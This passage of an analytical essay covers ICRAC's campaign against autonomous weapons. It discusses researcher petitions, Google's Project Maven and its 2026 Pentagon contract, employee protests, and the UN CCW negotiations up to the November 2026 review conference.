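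The text does not mention a duty of researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who signed it, came closer to describing one in a comment that ICRAC released in two versions. In the earlier version, he said researchers need to push for good applications and "against the production of killer robots". In the version dated a day later, he said they "need to push for positive applications of technology by supporting a ban". Only the later version presents supporting a ban as something researchers ought to do.

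The list shows that some eminent people wanted a ban, and that not all of them were hostile to the military. James Hendler, for instance, had been chief scientist of an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and had sat on a US Air Force advisory board. The list cannot show what share of the field agreed, because ICRAC gave no figure for those who saw the call and declined to sign. The 37 countries on the list include the United States, Israel and South Korea, but not China, Russia or Turkey. Asaro named all six as developers of such systems in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020).

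### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 ICRAC asked a company to refuse military work. Google was supplying software and engineers to help Project Maven label objects in drone footage. More than 3,100 Google employees had already objected. In May, ICRAC published an open letter supporting them, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, which made three demands of Google and its parent company:

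- end the Maven contract;
- commit not to develop military technologies, and not to let armed forces use the personal data it had collected;
- pledge to take no part in developing, making, trading or using autonomous weapons, and support efforts to ban them.

Human analysts reviewed what Maven's software labelled, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The letter argued that commanders who came to trust the labels would be tempted to cut back human review, and that the Pentagon already planned to install the software on the drones. Suchman, who co-wrote the letter, said in the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* that the project would lead to more "profiling and guilt by association" in the American drone programme.

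The second demand went well beyond ICRAC's own programme. The Berlin Statement would have let states keep remotely piloted armed drones, which someone would still have to build. A researcher could support a treaty against autonomous weapons and also think, without contradiction, that Google should work for the Pentagon.

On 7 June Google published a set of AI principles. According to Casilli's summary in *Open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018), the company pledged not to develop AI weapons but said it would still work with the military. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) reports that Google also did not renew the Maven contract. ICRAC therefore got roughly what it wanted on Maven and on building weapons, but not on military work in general.

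Casilli, who had signed the letter, presented the principles as following "our joint action". ICRAC's share of the credit is hard to judge. The letter had 1,179 signatures by 25 June, 18 days after Google's announcement, so some people may have signed too late to influence it. The employees had protested first, and a few had resigned. Google probably cared more about losing engineers than about the opinion of outside academics. The first hundred signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber, but many are anthropologists, sociologists and media scholars rather than technical experts, so the total is not comparable with the 272 of 2013.

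The pledge lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles and removed the passage on applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that the company, when asked about the change, pointed to a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". Because a company can withdraw a promise whenever it likes, ICRAC has good reason to want a treaty as well.

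### The disputes of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their systems in classified operations, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Anthropic refused to let its systems be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk".

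Staff at Google and OpenAI took Anthropic's side. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on an open letter in late February. Fortune (2026) put the count at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put it at nearly a thousand. The signatories asked their leaders to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had asked chief scientist Jeff Dean for the same limits. Some employees of both companies backed Anthropic in court, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute.

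Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, fought a classified AI contract with the Pentagon from inside the company and wrote a framework of limits and oversight for such contracts. Google announced the contract in April anyway. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, Turner accused powerful people and institutions of failing to keep their promises on AI ethics under pressure. Collins (2026) reported in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* that a Google director had resigned in June over the company's Pentagon contracts.

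Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on routing power through electrical grids, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Google's military contracts with Israel as well as the United States, and no longer believed the company's technology would do more good than harm. The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were objecting, according to *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026).

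The staff failed to stop the contract, even though they asked for less than Google's employees had in 2018, when those employees wanted the company out of Maven altogether. One likely reason is that fewer than a thousand people at two companies signed, compared with more than 3,100 at Google alone in 2018. The government was also pushing much harder, and it had shown what it would do to a company that refused.

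### Elected governments and unelected experts

Researchers who testify or sign petitions leave the decision to governments, which answers anyone who objects that defence is a matter for elected governments. Asaro described the campaign's members in 2020 as working with their own national governments to get action at the UN, which is ordinary lobbying. Sharkey almost invites the objection by calling himself "an unelected representative speaking on behalf of the public", since nobody chose him and much of the public may disagree with him.

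Refusal is harder to reconcile with democratic control. If only a few companies can build the best systems and all of them refuse, they have in effect overruled a government on something the law allows. The contract term "any lawful use" rests on the same objection. The 2018 letter replied that Google had itself entered military work without public debate, and that it had users all over the world but would be serving one country's armed forces. That criticism is fair, but it does not give Google's staff or ICRAC a democratic mandate either.

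A better reply is that a government can decide what it wants to buy, but it is not entitled to a particular engineer's labour and can look for someone else. Appealing to existing law also doesn't settle what the law should be, which is the question ICRAC wants governments to answer. So the objection has very little force against Liguori, though it has some against a joint refusal by every leading company.

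The founders mostly concede a related objection, that expertise in robotics is not expertise in law or strategy. Sharkey called his own move into ethics "a very sharp learning curve". ICRAC has recruited lawyers and arms control specialists, and Turner had experts in military and surveillance law review his framework. This answers the objection for the organisation, but only partly for its petitions. A roboticist's signature is good evidence about what robots can do, but it adds little to the claim that machines must not decide to kill, because roboticists have no more authority on that question than nurses or soldiers.

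Experts can disagree even on technical questions. Sharkey and Arkin, both experienced roboticists, bet a pint of beer on when machines would be able to tell civilians from combatants. Arkin expected the technology to be in operation within 25 years, and Sharkey thought this too optimistic. Sharkey's appeal to engineers assumed that those who understood the machines would distrust them, and that assumption is weaker now that the machines are much more capable.

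### If others do the work

The practical objection to refusing is that someone else will take the contract, and this has mostly proved true. Maven continued without Google and became the system that American forces used against Iran in 2026. When Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon cancelled its contract and later agreed one with OpenAI that allows autonomous attacks, according to *Also, a new open letter advocating for pro-human values*. The Pentagon also has several companies to choose from. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

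Refusal by researchers can be effective against a single project. In 2018, academics boycotted autonomous weapons work at KAIST, a South Korean university, and the Future of Life Institute called the boycott successful. But KAIST was easier to isolate than the Pentagon would be, because a university depends on foreign colleagues.

Rival states make the problem worse. If engineers in London and California refuse to build autonomous weapons but those in Moscow and Beijing do not, the weapons will still exist, in the hands of governments that may be less careful. Google's remark about democracies leading in AI is based on the same reasoning.

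The campaign says it wants a treaty because a treaty would bind competitors too. Asaro said in 2020 that the heads of two large arms companies, BAE Systems and Dassault, had said they would rather not build autonomous weapons but would do so if states demanded them. He thought such companies mainly needed to know the rules. He also argued that a ban would suit the major powers, because swarms of cheap robots would help smaller states threaten expensive aircraft carriers and jets. Altmann accepted from the start that the important arms-producing states would have to agree on mutual limits and on ways to check them.

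This answer works well for treaties but gives little support to refusal, which binds nobody else. Someone who resigns can still say that she does not want to take part in killing, even if someone else replaces her. That may be reason enough for her, but it concerns her own conduct and gives no grounds to expect that resigning will affect the weapons.

### Whether ICRAC speaks for the field

At first, ICRAC did not speak for the field. According to Altmann, most of the field was ignoring the problem, and even ICRAC's guests in Berlin disagreed. Support had grown by 2015, when the Future of Life Institute organised a researchers' letter. About 1,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it when it was released, and about a week later it had more than 17,000 signatures in total. The signatories included current and former presidents of professional associations. The letter is much better evidence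 of wide concern than ICRAC's 272 signatures, though people who felt strongly were still the most likely to sign.

ICRAC can be right about what machines can do even if most experts disagree. But it needs something like a majority when it uses its signatories as an authority, as Sharkey did in 2013 when he said that governments "need to listen to the experts' warnings", because other experts, such as Arkin, disagree with them.

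Signature counts don't show how many researchers agree. A survey would be better evidence if it drew a random sample and asked separately about autonomous weapons, targeting software such as Maven, and military work in general. Hendler had advised the US Air Force and signed the call for a ban, whereas Liguori left because of military contracts of any kind. A single question about "military AI" would record them only as agreeing or disagreeing with each other.

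## What ICRAC has done at the UN, and with what result

Only governments can adopt a treaty, and since 2014 ICRAC has tried to persuade their diplomats in Geneva, who discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 member states. The CCW is a framework with five separate protocols so far, each about one kind of weapon, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in Geneva would probably become the sixth protocol.

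### How the CCW works

The member states meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. They can also set up a Group of Governmental Experts to prepare proposals. After three years of informal meetings on autonomous weapons, they gave the subject to such a group, which first met in November 2017. The group can only make recommendations, and most of its speakers are diplomats.

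All these bodies decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. Many international bodies can settle a dispute by majority vote, but the CCW cannot, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International and openly favours a treaty, so his reports from Geneva are partisan about who is to blame, though unusually detailed. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from "an aspiration" into "a requirement without which action is impossible".

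The rule covers procedure as well as substance, so one state can stop a meeting before it discusses any weapons. Russia did this twice in the week before the 2026 review conference. The CCW's annual meetings on mines and on explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas, because Russia would accept the agendas only if the meetings restricted when observers could speak.

ICRAC takes part as an observer. It can make statements, hand out papers, hold side events and talk to delegates between sessions. It has no vote, but this matters little because the body never votes. Its more serious handicap is that it cannot object, as any member state can. Even if ICRAC persuaded 127 governments, an objection from the one remaining would prevent a treaty.

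### ICRAC in Geneva, 2014 to 2019

At the first meeting, in May 2014, ICRAC's Asaro and Sharkey both addressed the 87 countries present, and Sharkey debated Arkin in front of them. According to Sharkey, ICRAC members also took part in three lunchtime side events and made statements every day on legal, moral, technical and operational questions.

Five states called for a ban on autonomous weapons: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom stressed meaningful human control without asking for a ban. Only the Czech Republic and Israel described the weapons as desirable. None of the 24 states that spoke about next steps objected to more talks, which Sharkey took as a sign of interest in continuing and perhaps in new law. But more talks committed no state to anything, so the lack of objections is weak evidence of how many states wanted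 a treaty.

For the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts, ICRAC wrote delegates a memorandum of frequently asked questions. ICRAC began by explaining that "artificial intelligence" was an umbrella term for various techniques and did not imply "super intelligence". This was modest work, but probably useful to diplomats who had to discuss a technology they had not studied.

In March 2019 Asaro told the group that ICRAC was pleased that states were turning from defining the technology to discussing how people should control it. In August he commented on the chair's draft conclusions, and ICRAC prepared its working paper on human control for the same session. That year the member states endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles.

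Sharkey proposed this change of subject in 2014, but it is hard to give ICRAC much of the credit, because Article 36 had proposed it first and four governments were already stressing human control at the same meeting.

### A silence, then New York

ICRAC's news page lists nothing between a post about a book in September 2020 and a submission to the UN Secretary-General in May 2024. The group may have been less active in those years, it may have left the speaking to Stop Killer Robots, or nobody may have been updating the website. Some members did carry on as individuals, as Sharkey did before the House of Lords in 2023.

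Of the five posts since then, two were submissions responding to the UN Secretary-General's requests for views, and three were statements at the General Assembly's informal consultations in New York in May 2025. None was addressed to the Group of Governmental Experts, although it was still meeting in Geneva.

One attraction of New York was that the General Assembly includes every UN member and can decide by majority vote. ICRAC's speakers could also raise matters there that delegates in Geneva had neglected. Asaro said that ethics had not been the main subject in the Group of Governmental Experts for many years.

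In *Statement on Security in Open informal consultations at UN GA* (2025), Matthew Breay Bolton, an ICRAC member at Pace University, pointed out that arms treaties of the past three decades had usually obliged states to assist the people a weapon had harmed and to clean up contaminated land. He said debate about a treaty on autonomous weapons had neglected these duties. He asked who would deal with the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship, and how injured civilians would get medical care and see those responsible prosecuted.

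Bolton granted that the weapons had few victims so far. But he expected some states to stay outside any treaty, and thought armed groups might use the weapons too. He also warned that copying provisions from older treaties might weaken states' existing obligations. These are sensible concerns for people drafting a treaty, but the states in Geneva had not yet agreed to start drafting one.

### The rolling text

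In 2023 the CCW's members told the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This left open whether the result would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The Netherlands chaired the group and from 2024 presented successive drafts of these elements, known as the rolling text.

Support for using the text as a basis for negotiations grew quickly, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) documents. In September 2025 Brazil expressed this support in a joint statement on behalf of 42 countries. Another 26 countries took the same position for the first time at the group's session in March 2026, many through a statement by the African members. Automated Decision Research monitors governments' positions for Stop Killer Robots, so it has an interest in high numbers,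 but it publishes the list of states it counts.

The published totals measure different things:

| Date | What the states supported | Number |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | A ban on fully autonomous weapons | 5 |
| September 2026 | Negotiations based on the rolling text | 76, of which 70 are CCW members |
| November 2026 | A legally binding instrument | 98 |

The last figure is the coalition's own, from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have ever expressed general support for a binding instrument, which is more than the CCW's whole membership and so must include states outside it. A binding instrument could permit most autonomous weapons and merely regulate them, so it would be wrong to say that support for a ban had risen from 5 to 98.

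Opinion was more evenly divided among the states that spoke most. Of the 26 most active in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Russia spoke more often than any other state.

The group held its last session in early September. Løvold called the report it adopted "heavily watered-down" and blamed the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The group's mandate was about to expire, so the review conference in November had to decide what came next.

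### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute was again about observers. Russia wanted their statements confined to one slot at the end of the day, with a guarantee that the slot would end if any state complained that an observer was being political. Its target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine, but the restriction would also have applied to groups like ICRAC.

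The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported it early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

1. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they have not agreed.
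2. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Hardly anyone knew what a framework protocol was.
3. During the night, supporters of a treaty accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and then without one.
4. At about 2 a.m. the draft was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
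5. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report in 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

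The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, which gave the ministry a reason to praise the result. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement". The wording is slightly stronger than in 2023, when states asked for elements of an instrument, because they have now asked for the instrument itself. But any state can still block it in 2028, or agree to it only as a set of voluntary guidelines.

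How far the conference excluded observers is uncertain. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc writes that Russia kept them out and that the talks went ahead informally to get around its veto. Løvold confirms that states bargained over the text in a closed-door meeting. He does not say whether campaigners were excluded from the whole conference, though he knew what was on the screen at 2 a.m. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) quotes a campaigner speaking on the sidelines in Geneva on the final day. Observers probably lost their usual chance to speak and were not in the room for the decisive bargaining, but continued to lobby outside it.

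### Who resisted, and why

Russia did most of the blocking. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, as Foulkes (2026) reported for NPR in *Killer robots*. Israel also opposed binding rules, and two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had resisted them.

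Accounts of the conference give much more detail about what these governments refused than about why. The most likely reason is that many of them make or are buying such weapons and do not want to fall behind. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command only a month earlier. Foulkes likewise says of the arms race in general that no country wants to come second.

The supporters of a treaty also made concessions. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had said on Friday. Russia, however, was content with no agreement, which gave it the stronger position under a consensus rule.

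### How much was ICRAC's doing

In 2009, ICRAC's founders wanted states to discuss five matters. The campaign has led to lasting UN talks on only one of them, autonomy, and no treaty prohibits autonomous weapons. The talks in Geneva do not cover nuclear-armed robots or robot weapons in space. They also do not cover limits on remotely piloted drones, which the coalition left out of its demands. Foulkes cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, and people still control such drones remotely. The founders' programme therefore covered a weapon that now kills many more civilians than fully autonomous weapons do.

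The dates suggest that ICRAC could not have brought about the talks alone. Governments took little notice until Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, 18 months before the first UN meeting. In 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. Heyns reported to governments as their appointed expert, which gave him an official hearing that ICRAC lacked. The United States also issued its directive on autonomous weapons during those 18 months, so nobody can say with confidence which of these events mattered most.

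In *Lost Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter offers an explanation of the delay. She argues that a few central organisations largely decide which causes a network of campaigners takes up, and the early campaign against autonomous weapons is one of her cases. On this view, ICRAC had the idea but needed Human Rights Watch to make the idea respectable, which fits the dates well. ICRAC may still have influenced Human Rights Watch, since the two were in contact before the report, but ICRAC was not the only group calling for a ban by then.

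The Red Cross has had more influence than ICRAC on what a treaty might contain, and ICRAC adopted the Red Cross's two-tier approach. Governments recognise the Red Cross as a guardian of the Geneva Conventions. In August 2026, its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly appealed to states to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

ICRAC's most distinctive contribution was probably to supply the campaign with people who could answer technical questions, and to do so before any larger organisation was interested. Neither ICRAC's own posts nor the reports from Geneva give an example of a government crediting ICRAC with changing its mind, or of a phrase in the rolling text that came from one of ICRAC's papers, either of which would support a larger claim.

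### Whether to leave the CCW

Many campaigners now want to negotiate elsewhere. Elke Schwarz, an ICRAC vice-chair, called the November result a "damp squib outcome" that raises doubts about the viability of the current framework. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process".

Her models were the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). In both cases states that wanted a ban stopped waiting for the CCW and negotiated one among themselves. States could also go through the General Assembly, where a majority started the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no state could veto them.

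An obvious objection is that such a treaty would leave out the states that matter most. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of those three treaties, and the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had joined the landmine treaty but decided in 2025 to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

The landmine campaign may also be a poor model. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who has been a member of ICRAC, argued that the campaign had followed earlier disarmament campaigns too closely. By the 1990s landmines had injured thousands of people, and campaigners could bring survivors to meet diplomats. Anyone can also recognise a mine, whereas autonomy may be visible only in a weapon's software, as Sparrow had warned.

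A treaty without the main military powers could still do some good. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that criminals and armed groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. If 98 states banned the sale of these weapons and controlled the parts, such groups would have fewer suppliers. The treaty's members could also agree on what counts as human control, and their definition might influence the rules of armies that cooperate with theirs.

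It would do much less about escalation. Two rival powers with fast autonomous weapons could still stumble into a war if neither had signed.

Staying in the CCW doesn't solve that problem either, as long as Russia and the United States can veto binding rules there. The choice of forum therefore depends less on those two than on the states in between. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, although the United States and Russia did not. If these four also joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would cover several advanced armies and arms industries. But in November 2026 Britain and Japan resisted binding rules, while France and Germany offered compromises. Campaigners who leave the CCW would have to win over all four first.
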